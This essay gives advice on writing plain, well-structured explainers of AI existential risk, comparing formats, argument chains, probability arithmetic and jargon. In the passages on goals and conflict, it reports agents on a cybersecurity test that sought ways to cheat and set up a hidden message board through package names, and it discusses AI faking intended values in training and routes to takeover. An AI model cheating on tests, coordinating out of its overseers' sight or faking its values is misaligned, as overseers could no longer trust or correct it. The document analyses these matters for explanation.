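Writers can avoid part of the dilemma by layering, which means giving everyone a short text and letting interested readers open more. AISafety.info does this with two versions. The short one is for people who will read only one article. The long one has 14 articles in four groups, each taking three to five minutes to read, or 42 to 70 minutes in total. The team wants each article to work alone, so that somebody can send a friend the one that answers the friend's question. Despite this length, the long version's opening page, *Intro to AI safety*, says that it can give only a rough overview, and it links to other articles for details.

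MIRI fits its layers onto one page. Seven paragraphs of the *Briefing* end with a link marked "More", and *The Problem* opens with a note directing hurried readers back to the *Briefing*. MIRI (2024) also made a print version with endnotes in place of the links, which helps lawmakers who read on paper.

The commenter who described the dilemma recommended collapsible sections, which are headings that reveal more text when clicked. The commenter told AISafety.info that people can see from a collapsible section's title that the writer has dealt with their objection, even if they never open it, while footnotes are better for details that most people can safely ignore. The commenter added that links interrupt the reading more, though they may suit a long digression that few people will want. Very short collapsible sections look odd, and the commenter thought that a page with nearly everything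 inside them would be too much for a general audience.

This was one person's advice, and nobody in the exchange had tested it. The point about titles seems right, because a title can acknowledge an objection in ten words when answering it would take 150. The commenter also warned that many people may open every section by default, which would leave the article just as long for them.

It is worse to put something in a lower layer that readers needed in the top one. On their book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they didn't intend the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting to a friend who is about to drink poison that they'll die, even though a doctor might just save them. Far more people will see the title than the explanation. A qualification that changes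 what a claim means should stay beside the claim, though details such as the training history of AlphaGo Zero can safely go behind a link.

### What each format makes easy and what it hides

A linear essay is the easiest format for showing how one step depends on another. Sabien's eleventh section can combine the previous ten because the reader has just read them. But a row of similar sections makes every step look equally solid. Readers who aren't told which step is weakest have to work it out themselves, usually while the prose is moving them on to the next step.

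Bulleted news explainers, such as Scribner's, are quicker to scan. Labels like "Why it matters" let people find what they want and leave. But bullets encourage writers to drop connecting words like "because" and "unless", which all but the shortest arguments need.

Questions and answers suit readers who already have a doubt. The second question in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is the objection that AIs aren't even as smart as rats, so it must be too early to worry, and the answer begins with "Maybe". The format is also easy to update. The same answer says that no AI can pass a first-grade reading test, which was reasonable in 2016 but is plainly false now, and an editor could replace that sentence without changing the rest. But readers can lose track of how the answers fit together, and the writer, who chooses the questions, can word an objection so that it is easy to answer.

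Stories help hold people's attention. AISafety.info gave its short version more of a narrative to draw readers in, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had great success with a film of the *AI 2027* scenario. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, thought this was partly because a story makes people want to keep watching. Viewers complained that the film was too speculative, and one critic objected that it didn't make an argument. Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told, and a viewer who rejects one implausible event may think they have refuted the whole case. A writer who uses a scenario should say which parts the argument needs and which are there only to help the reader picture it.

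A talk has the tightest word limit. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening speeds, notes that people read silently almost twice as fast as they typically speak. Listeners can understand speech at up to 275 words per minute, so someone watching a recording can speed it up, but a live audience can't do that, check a source or go back to a definition. But a speaker who takes questions can answer the objections that people in the room actually have and skip the rest, which no written format does as well.

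Comics make a difficult subject look approachable. Nicky Case, in *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, uses a character called Robot Catboy Maid and divides the problems of AI into those of "logic" and those of "intuition", which roughly correspond to older hand-written programs and newer deep learning. The series is also layered, since readers can start with a bulleted summary and a single picture that sums it up, but it isn't short. Case released it over time in three parts. Pictures can also oversimplify. One reader on LessWrong objected to a drawing of AI switching from logic to intuition around 2000, and would have chosen 2012, when a deep learning system won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Case had said in the text that the picture was an oversimplification, but people are likely to remember the drawing for longer than the caveat, so important caveats are better placed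 in the caption.

Video can combine all of these. The Rational Animations script is built around one image, a line that tracks AI capabilities from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2025, then continues through AI that designs better AI to "incomprehensible machine gods". A viewer grasps the idea of extrapolation at once. But the script doesn't specify what the vertical axis measures, so the animator can choose any distance between today's systems and machine gods. In an essay, the writer would have to put that step into words, where a reader could question it.

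Editing can also hide context. The video *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all* quotes alarming answers from chatbots. A critic on LessWrong read the transcripts and found that the user had asked for more "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt" replies. Viewers heard the answers without this instruction, which considerably changes how much the answers are worth as evidence. Video makers can avoid this problem by showing the whole prompt on screen or leaving the answer out.

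### How much of a video people watch

The main attraction of video is its reach. AISafety.info hoped its written introductions would get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. 80,000 Hours expected its *AI 2027* film to get 15,000 to 50,000, but by December 2025 it had 8.9 million. A second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million.

Most of these views were partial. Messinger reports that the average view covered 29% of the first film and 35% of the second. Dividing the total hours watched by the number of views gives a little over nine minutes per view, enough to hear perhaps 1,700 words. Other channels have similar figures. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch (2025) compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTube channels and assumed, after talking to creators, that people watch about a third of a video. One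 creator replied that people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of the running time of his most popular podcasts.

Abramovitch found that well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes gave more viewing time per dollar than long podcasts or very short clips, after adjusting for the quality of the audience and message. This is only weak evidence about the best length, because he chose the adjustments himself, the sample was small, and one creator disputed several of the figures.

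The completion figures are more useful for deciding what to put first. In the Rational Animations script, ControlAI's name appears only at the end, in a note of thanks followed by an appeal to join its campaign. Many viewers will have left by then, and those who don't read the video's description won't know that a campaign group helped write the script. A label or an important objection should come in the first third.

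Films are also expensive to make and hard to correct. Messinger puts the cost of the two films at about $160,000 and $174,000, including staff time, and each took around ten weeks. Updating a sentence in an essay takes a minute, while the film-makers sometimes needed a reshoot or a new voiceover to fix a point even before release. They had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed what anyone did. Their estimates of the value of an hour's viewing ranged from a third to one three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

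With a range that wide, it would be hard to justify replacing a written explainer with a film, but a film can be a good way to find readers for one. AISafety.info planned its introductions with this in mind. Rob Miles, who makes some of the best-known videos on AI safety, was preparing a video that would link to them, and the team expected it to bring many visitors.

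## Building the argument step by step

A six-minute overview has room for about 600 words of argument, enough for four or five premises with a reason for each. Four short cases show which premises writers keep at that length. One is Linch Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026), which a would-be critic praised for its moderation. Another is *The Basic Case For Doom*, a 2025 blog post by someone who thought Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides had obscured a fairly simple argument. The other two are the 2025 reunion talk and the four-point summary at the start of AISafety.info's long introduction.

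| | Zhang | *The Basic Case For Doom* | Reunion talk | AISafety.info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI | The largest tech companies are building it | We will build it | The AI is far smarter than the smartest person ever | It may come soon |
| Goals | Many systems will seek goals in the real world | It will have long-term goals | It has goals | It may pursue its own goals |
| Control over the goals | We can't specify them or verify what the systems will do | We won't be able to align it | They conflict with human goals | They may not match ours |
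| Outcome | It can all end very badly | It kills everyone or does something similarly bad | It gains massive influence, possibly killing us | It may take over, and extinction is possible |
| Misuse | Not a premise | Not a premise | Discussed outside the argument | Not in the summary |
| Self-improving AI | Left out | Left out | Explained before the argument | Left out |

All four cases rest on the same claims: very capable AI will exist, it will pursue goals, people can't reliably set or check those goals, and a conflict would go badly for people. AISafety.info's last point, that humanity has no real plan and the reader may be able to help, is a call to action and adds nothing to the argument.

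The strength of each explainer's conclusion depends on its verbs. AISafety.info's summary uses "may" or "could" at every step, so it shows at most that a catastrophe is possible. Zhang's last step uses "can", so a reader could accept all four steps and still put the chance of disaster at 1%. *The Basic Case For Doom* uses "will" or "won't" throughout. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the academic version of the argument and advise readers to treat it as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. An explainer that uses "will" for every step makes a stronger claim than plausibility.

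The reunion speaker named terrorism and people using AI to gain power as risks, but neither appears in the five propositions, which are only about an AI with its own goals. That was a sensible way to handle misuse in a short talk, because the audience heard about it without the argument having to cover it.

The reunion speaker was also the only one to mention that AI could speed up its own improvement by doing AI research. Zhang's case for expecting very capable AI rests on the companies' money and the trend so far, without this loop. Leaving the loop out saves words and gives the writer one less claim to defend. A writer who includes it needs evidence of how fast it runs, because people have been using technology to improve technology for centuries, and such loops can be slow.

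Only *The Basic Case For Doom* comes close to making extinction a premise, and even there the blogger adds "something similarly bad". Vermeer's argument that killing everyone would be very hard is a serious objection to a case that depends on extinction, but a much weaker one if the case needs only a permanent loss of control.

### Companies will build very capable AI

The simplest reason to expect human-level or superhuman AI is that rich companies are trying to build it. Zhang points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all said this is their goal, and that they have spent billions of dollars on it. *The Basic Case For Doom* adds that AI went from GPT-2, which was useless, to GPT-5 within a few years, and that we can't rule out an equally large advance beyond GPT-5 in the coming decades.

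Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, is a good critic to test these premises against because she takes the risk seriously. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines the argument, lists the gaps she sees in it, and describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but says she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

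She doubts this premise because she questions how far AI can surpass people. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and forks can hardly be made better. She also notes that "human level" will rise because people will have AI tools too. An AI system that makes art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator.

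Grace guesses that, overall, AI has plenty of room to outperform humans. In a contest such as a war or a market, a small advantage may be enough, since a slightly better player can keep winning. A commenter on her post responded to the point about tools by arguing that two AIs working together would beat a person working with an AI if the person is the slower and weaker partner.

Writers who compress this premise tend to state a trend as if it had no exceptions. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human at it. A reader objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essays and code, among other things, and the reply conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. Chess programs took about forty years to get from amateur level, which Grace dates to the 1950s, to beating the world champion in 1997. MIRI's argument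 didn't require progress to be as fast as the passage claimed.

Writers also confuse the claim "will be built" with the claim "will be built soon". Zhang separates the two and says that the case for worry doesn't depend on the exact date.

### It will pursue goals

Zhang argues that customers will pay for AI that does more than answer questions, which responds to the many newcomers who picture superintelligence as just a better chatbot. An army will often prefer a drone that can assess a new battlefield and make its own plan over one that finds targets and waits for a slow human. A factory owner would value an AI that runs the whole factory more than one that gives good advice. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* adds that even if most systems remain tools, some people will build agents for reasons of their own, or just for fun.

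Grace agrees that goal-directed AI is useful, but thinks the term covers very different machines. One kind is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of how good the world is. Such a system has a reason to control anything that affects its score, even if its goal looks harmless. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but would become rivals if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

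Other systems bring about a result in familiar circumstances without searching for new ways to get it. Grace calls them weak pseudo-agents. Her example is a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, with no drive to improve itself or look for unusual ways of tidying. She suspects that customers may prefer systems closer to this. If a maximiser with slightly wrong goals would wreck the world, a weaker one would cause its owner a lot of smaller trouble, and employers already tend to prefer people who follow the rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

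Events since 2022 have weakened part of this objection. Grace wrote that if the objection was right, most demand might be for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and that training would never produce an agent unexpectedly. Companies now sell agents, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how some of them behave. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* describes the incident, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, by its designers' estimate. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One found that other agents used the same store of software packages, and that names in the store could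 carry messages. A message board grew out of this, and about 1,200 agents ended up on it.

A weak pseudo-agent wouldn't look for a route like that. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is a short-term goal, and Grace separately argues that a takeover makes sense only for a system with goals that reach well into the future. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for better chess later. Grace isn't convinced that training on short tasks produces long-term goals.

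Short explainers often skip this objection by going straight from "can pursue goals" to "will want power". *The Basic Case For Doom* goes from a superintelligence that can perform very long tasks to a superintelligent agent within one sentence, although being able to do long tasks isn't the same as having long-term goals. The idea that connects goals to power is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for a wide variety of goals, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. Bales and colleagues also report the objection that even if most possible goals make power useful, AI systems won't get their goals at random, and the ones they end up with may not make power useful.

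An explainer can give both the reasoning and the uncertainty in two sentences: "An AI with a long-term goal would have a reason to gain money and computing power and to avoid being switched off, because these help with most goals. Whether it would act on that reason depends on what it learned in training."

### Nobody can reliably set or check the goals

Zhang's reason is that "AI is grown, not built". Developers first train a network on thousands of libraries' worth of text until it is extremely good at predicting the next word. Then they put it in various situations and reinforce the behaviour they want. They can observe that behaviour but can't tell what goal is behind it.

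Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which protected it from the monsters. When the researchers moved it somewhere with no monsters, it kept collecting shields even though it no longer needed them. While monsters were present, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it was seeking safety or shields.

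The best sceptical reply is that an AI's values may not need to match ours exactly. Grace points out that people's values differ, so "human values" cover a range. An AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than having some other human decide the future. She also expects training to get close. Image generators learned faces from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose. A commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom* similarly compared alignment to car safety, which nobody expects to "solve" once and for all, and argued that an AI good enough to sell must already be partly aligned.

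Grace names the main weakness in her own argument. A system might understand that it is in training and imitate the values its developers want, in which case there would be no reason for its real values to be close to the intended ones. Zhang expects this problem to grow as systems get better at recognising when someone is testing them. One of Grace's commenters also noticed a gap in the comparison with faces: it is much harder to test what an AI has learned about values than to see whether a face has a nose.

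The commenter's point about products that sell is harder to dismiss in a piece for general readers, because many of them use a polite and helpful chatbot every day. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* makes a useful distinction. When people talk about alignment in today's systems, they usually mean control over visible behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to dispose of a corpse. Companies mostly achieve this control. The premise is about the goals of much more capable systems, and an explainer that uses "alignment" for both will seem to contradict what readers can see for themselves.

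Shortening an argument can also turn uncertainty about whether something can be done into a claim that it can't. *The Basic Case For Doom* lists as its third premise that we won't be able to align superintelligent AI. The reasons it gives support only the weaker claim that no known method definitely works, so nobody should be very confident of success. The blogger later gives the premise a probability of 30%, and so thinks that it is probably false as worded. "Nobody knows how to ensure that superintelligent AI is aligned" would have been accurate and about as short.

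### A conflict would go badly for people

If the first three premises are true, there are capable AI systems whose goals differ from ours. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* argues that working against people would be useful to such an AI, because they could interfere with its plans. This is a reply to the hope that the AI would go off and do its own thing, leaving its makers free to try again. Zhang gives two ways such an AI might kill people. It might act first to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence, or people might die as a side effect, for example if it made the planet much colder so that data centres ran better.

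Bales and colleagues list three ways AI systems might gain enough power for this. They might be far more capable than people, or there might be huge numbers of them, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army does when it lets AI control its drones.

Grace's longest set of objections concerns this step. She doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from everything other people have discovered and built. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So, she argues, an AI somewhat smarter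 than a person shouldn't be able to out-invent a whole society.

She also thinks that taking over is usually a bad way to get what one wants. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take too much effort and too many resources to be worth considering. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might likewise just sell people a huge number of products instead of taking over.

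These points are strongest against a single system slightly above the human level and weaker against a very large number of systems working together, as Grace accepts. Her best guess is that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, and she thinks systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. She thinks the open questions are how much AI work there will be and how much of it will serve the AI systems' own aims. The 1,200 agents on the message board are some evidence on coordination, since nobody had told them to work together, but not on how much power such a group could get.

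Using chess to support this premise leaves out how an AI would gain power in the first place. *The Basic Case For Doom* says that the best human could play for a thousand years without beating the best program. But chess players start with equal pieces and can use nothing else, while a new AI system starts with no property or legal rights, on hardware that somebody else owns. A writer who uses the comparison should explain in the next sentence how the AI might get from there to real power. The three routes in Bales and colleagues' review would be enough.

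Grace objects to the argument as a whole by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI system", which is also a good editing test. Corporations pursue goals that aren't quite humanity's and can do far more than any individual, so by the same reasoning they should have ruined the world. The natural answers are that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the original argument should then include these points. Many short cases leave them out, and one sentence would fix that: "Unlike a company, a group of AI systems could carry on without any human employees."

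### Multiplying the steps

A reader can find every premise fairly likely and still find the conclusion unlikely, because all the premises have to be true together and their probabilities multiply.

| Probability of each step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 60% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

*The Basic Case For Doom* gives its four premises probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. Showing this calculation helps newcomers understand how someone can expect to survive and still be worried. It also lets readers put in their own numbers.

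The multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Ignoring this can change the answer a lot. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of failing if superintelligence arrives within a decade, because there is little time to prepare, and a 10% chance if it arrives later. With even odds on the date, the overall chance of failure is 30%. The blogger's chain is about what happens if superintelligence arrives within the decade, so the right figure to use is 50%, which gives an answer of over 10%. Using the overall 30% instead gives 6%.

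The premises and the conclusion should also cover the same period. The blogger's 50% for the first premise covers the next ten years, but the conclusion is about the chance that AI kills everyone in "the next few decades". The first figure should be higher over that longer period. If it were 90% and the others stayed the same, the total would be 11%.

Some critics think that long chains are misleading even when people know the formula. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chances at 2%. That is an average of about 52% per stage, which sounds generous for an outsider. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that a forecast was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the example shows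 how the method can fail. If Trump had survived the first three stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the later figures should have been well above 52%.

The same is true of a reader who gives low odds to every step because AI seems overhyped. The third premise matters only if companies have built superintelligence and it is pursuing long-term goals, in which case the hype was justified. The reader has to estimate the remaining odds assuming this has happened, which is difficult to do honestly.

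The number of steps is also partly up to the writer. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by using many steps and setting each probability a little too low. People tend to accept middling probabilities as reasonable, so nobody objects until the total comes out tiny. In the table, going from four steps to eight at 60% each cuts the answer from 13% to 2%. Leaving the argument whole is no better, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. A sensible compromise is to use four or five steps and then check whether the total looks right on its own.

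A chain also covers only one route to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster needs all of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. The disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. Suppose the four-step route has a 13% chance, and two other routes, catastrophic misuse and a gradual loss of control, have a 5% chance each. The total chance of disaster is then between 13% and 23%, or about 21% if the routes are independent.

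This can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each would give a 65% chance of disaster, and a writer can always think of ten routes. Most of them will share causes, such as the arrival of very capable AI, so treating them as independent makes the total too high.

### A list instead of a chain

In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of separate arguments with a few counterarguments for each, and invited readers to vote on them. The four-step case is one of the ten arguments.

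| Argument | The claim in brief | One of the counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI with harmful goals gains power | Corporations fit the same description |
| Second species | People dominate animals through greater abilities, so AI would dominate people | Human dominance may come from culture and communication |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI decides better, so people hand over most decisions | People already use software far better than they are and stay in charge |
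| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to choose | AI may speed up human decisions as well |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that others find catastrophic | So does anything that gives people power |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other deadly technologies | Technologies that deadly may not be feasible soon |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they may go badly wrong | People have long used biological products they didn't fully understand |
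| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | Its effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large effects bring large risks | Electricity has large effects too |
| Expert opinion | Median estimates in several expert groups are often 0.4% to 5% | None of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events so far ahead |

The great advantage of the list is that a newcomer can reject one argument without rejecting the subject. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that many people who find the usual rogue AI case implausible have mistakenly dismissed existential risk altogether. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. *The Basic Case For Doom* offers no other argument to a reader who gets stuck at its second premise. One commenter was in a similar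 position, doubting that AI would develop its own long-term goals but thinking that humans using it could do catastrophic harm. They called it perhaps ten times as risky as nuclear weapons.

The list also has drawbacks. It gives each argument the same space, though "large impacts" is much weaker than "catastrophic tools". A reader who is losing track may simply count ten arguments, which would be misleading because they aren't all separate. According to a footnote, the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and some reach the same catastrophe through different concepts. "Second species" and "competent non-aligned agents" overlap heavily. The argument from expert opinion doesn't describe a route to disaster, and the experts presumably had some of the other nine arguments in mind when they gave their estimates. Another reader complained that at least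 half of the arguments were extremely poorly defined, and wanted to know which countermeasures would work against which type of risk.

A chain of connected steps teaches better than a list of separate arguments. Someone who has followed four connected steps can say which one they doubt and look for evidence about it, but after reading ten separate summaries they may remember only that there were a lot of arguments. For a short overview, it makes sense to give one chain in full, then two or three sentences on the routes to catastrophe it leaves out, starting with misuse. A longer piece has room for the list, preferably cut to four or five distinct entries.

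### What a careful outsider accepted

The mathematician Timothy Gowers worked through these steps in public. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, like Gowers a Fields medallist, left mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Gowers to advise the institute he was founding, and Gowers agreed, mainly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. That October, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he reported how far he had got, for readers at the stage he had recently been at. He said he was far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

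Gowers thinks of a debate like this in layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear the claim, the second the standard replies, the third the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections were all in the first layer. His main one was that an AI couldn't want to kill us all unless it had wants, and it wasn't clear that AI had any. He used this objection in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was because his arguments didn't interest Yudkowsky.

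He has since given up that objection. Cheung summarises the later part of the post as a chain of three conditional probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it can if it wants to. Gowers puts the first at "basically 100%". He counts outward behaviour as a want if it can reasonably be thought of as fulfilling aims that come from the system's training, whether or not the system feels anything. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it show beyond reasonable doubt that AI has wants in this sense.

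If the first factor is nearly 1, his remaining uncertainty must be about the other two. His chain divides the argument differently from Zhang's. It has no separate step for building superintelligence, and it combines the difficulty of setting an AI's goals with the AI's reasons for harming people in one step. That second step therefore has to cover most of what Grace disputes, including whether the goals are long-term, whether they are close enough to ours, and whether killing people would be a sensible way to achieve them.

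His definition of "want" makes the first step easy to accept because it requires only that an AI behave as if it has aims. By that definition, the agents in the cybersecurity test wanted to pass. An explainer can borrow the definition, but it has to use "want" in the same sense in the next step. Otherwise it will treat readers who accepted only that limited claim as if they had also agreed that an AI would like to be in charge.

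## Writing it in plain language

Linch Zhang (2026) wrote his four-step case after reading earlier introductions to AI risk and deciding that they overcomplicated the argument. In a forum post about the essay, he complained that they included too many irrelevant details, used overly complex analogies and answered objections from insiders' debates at length. Many also discussed the debate itself ("this is why I disagree with Yudkowsky"), sounded like science fiction or relied on jargon.

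All six faults are easy to find. The examples below come from Zhang's own essay and two other pieces. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, is an answer on their book's website. *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* is a draft for lay readers that its author posted on LessWrong for comments.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous detail | Soares and Yudkowsky answer the question in nine words, then go on to Meta's offers of up to $200 million for a single researcher | Stop after the answer, or give one figure |
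| Overcomplex analogy | In *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all*, a genie grants three wishes and the third undoes the first two, but AI may grant only one | Say that following an instruction literally can do harm |
| Answering insiders | Zhang lists philosophical debates that his argument doesn't depend on, such as whether AI is "phenomenologically conscious" | Say once that AI doesn't need feelings to do harm |
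| Remarks about the debate or its authors | Soares and Yudkowsky tell readers how long each of them has worked in the field | Move this to a note about the authors |
| Science fiction | *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* has nanobots and a superintelligence that becomes all but omniscient | Use a real incident, such as the agents' message board of July 2026 |
| Jargon | *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* has a section headed "Instrumental convergence" | Put the claim in the heading: "Power helps with most goals" |

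Zhang admits that his own essay has some of these faults. He left in extraneous details because he naturally writes that way and couldn't find a way to make the piece entertaining without them. One such detail compares human deaths in a war between AI systems to bat deaths in the first Gulf War. He also kept some jargon, such as "base model", though he explains it.

He thinks the ideal essay would deal with objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but says he wasn't skilled enough to do this for all the common ones. An overview can clear up small misunderstandings this way, but it has to state the strongest objections openly.

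### Jargon and the curse of knowledge

Jargon is technical vocabulary that people rarely use outside a particular field. Writers have trouble noticing their own because of the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* gives the example of someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut and might guess that 80% of people know this, when only 50% do. *Political polarization* lists studies that found the same problem at work, for example among doctors who overestimate what their patients know about medicine.

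Professional writers may also read differently from their audience. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) reports more than 30,000 field experiments with *The Washington Post* and Upworthy, in which readers preferred simpler headlines. In a follow-up experiment, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers found that general readers skipped over complex headlines and concentrated on simple ones. Professional writers didn't show this pattern, so they may not notice which headlines put readers off.

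Experiments suggest that defining jargon helps less than writers expect. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), 650 American adults read three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and others read plain versions. One technical sentence was "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." The plain version credited "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky", according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020).

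Readers rated the plain versions easier to process than the technical ones, with averages of 5.27 and 4.57 on a seven-point scale. Half of the people who read the technical versions could hover over a term to see its definition, but this made no difference to their ratings. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more. Ohio State University reports that the same participants were less interested in science after reading jargon, again whether or not they had definitions. Hillary Shulman, who led that analysis, thinks difficult words signal to readers "that they don't belong".

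This doesn't show that definitions are useless. Bullock and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, and readers had to look for the definitions. The scale also included statements like "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition can explain a strange word without making it familiar. People who had definitions were slightly more supportive of the technologies.

In *How to Put It Plainly?*, Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) tested what 2,288 people in Germany learned from summaries of psychological research. Each summary left technical terms unexplained, explained them in a glossary or replaced them with everyday words.

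| How the summary handled technical terms | Correct answers about the content |
|---|---|
| Replaced them with everyday words | 68.8% |
| Left them unexplained | 63.6% |
| Explained them in a glossary | 62.0% |

The difference between the bottom two rows could easily be due to chance. Readers did find the summary with the glossary satisfactorily accessible and understandable, so a glossary may leave people feeling better informed than they are.

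Good explainers usually define a term in the sentence that uses it, a method neither experiment tested. The physicist and novelist Alan Lightman gives similar advice in Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*. He says there is almost always a non-technical way to express a technical idea, but that a term can serve as shorthand once the writer has defined it. A sensible rule is to replace a term that appears once or twice, and to define and keep one that readers will need again. In a six-minute overview, "superintelligence" is probably worth keeping because readers will also see it in the news, but "substrate independence" can be replaced with "computers could be intelligent too."

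Software can find some of the jargon that a writer no longer notices. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* describes the De-jargonizer, which colours the words in a text according to how common they are. Such a tool is worse at catching common words that have a special meaning. Kerwer and colleagues give the example of "attachment", which has a much more specific meaning for psychologists than for other people. Explainers about AI are full of such words, including "agent", "reward" and "alignment", and only a reader from outside the field is likely to catch them.

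### The plain-language standard and the grade score

ISO's *Plain language* (2023), the international standard numbered ISO 24495-1, defines plain language as communication whose wording, structure and design let the intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. It recommends familiar words, clear and concise sentences, concise paragraphs and a respectful tone. More unusually, it also recommends that writers consider what emotional state people will be in when they read the document. This matters a good deal for explainers of existential risk, because they discuss the reader's possible death.

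ISO cares more about how well readers can use a document than about "mechanical measures such as readability formulas", and says that only continual evaluation can ensure that they can use it. But formulas are quick and free, and writers use them all the time, so it helps to know what they measure. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade at which someone could read a text:

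Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A score of 8 means that a typical 13- or 14-year-old should be able to read the text. An essay by Lyle Cantor, one of several that Scott Alexander tested on readers of his blog in 2016, contains a much harder sentence. It begins "Omohundro uses von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics to analyze the likely convergent behavior" and ends "of most rational artificial intelligences of human equivalent or greater-than human intelligence". In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, one reader asked how anyone outside AI research was supposed to understand the sentence, and a mathematician hated it too.

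Here is a plain version:

> Steve Omohundro used a theory from economics to work out how an AI at least as smart as a person would act. He argued that most such systems would act alike in some ways.

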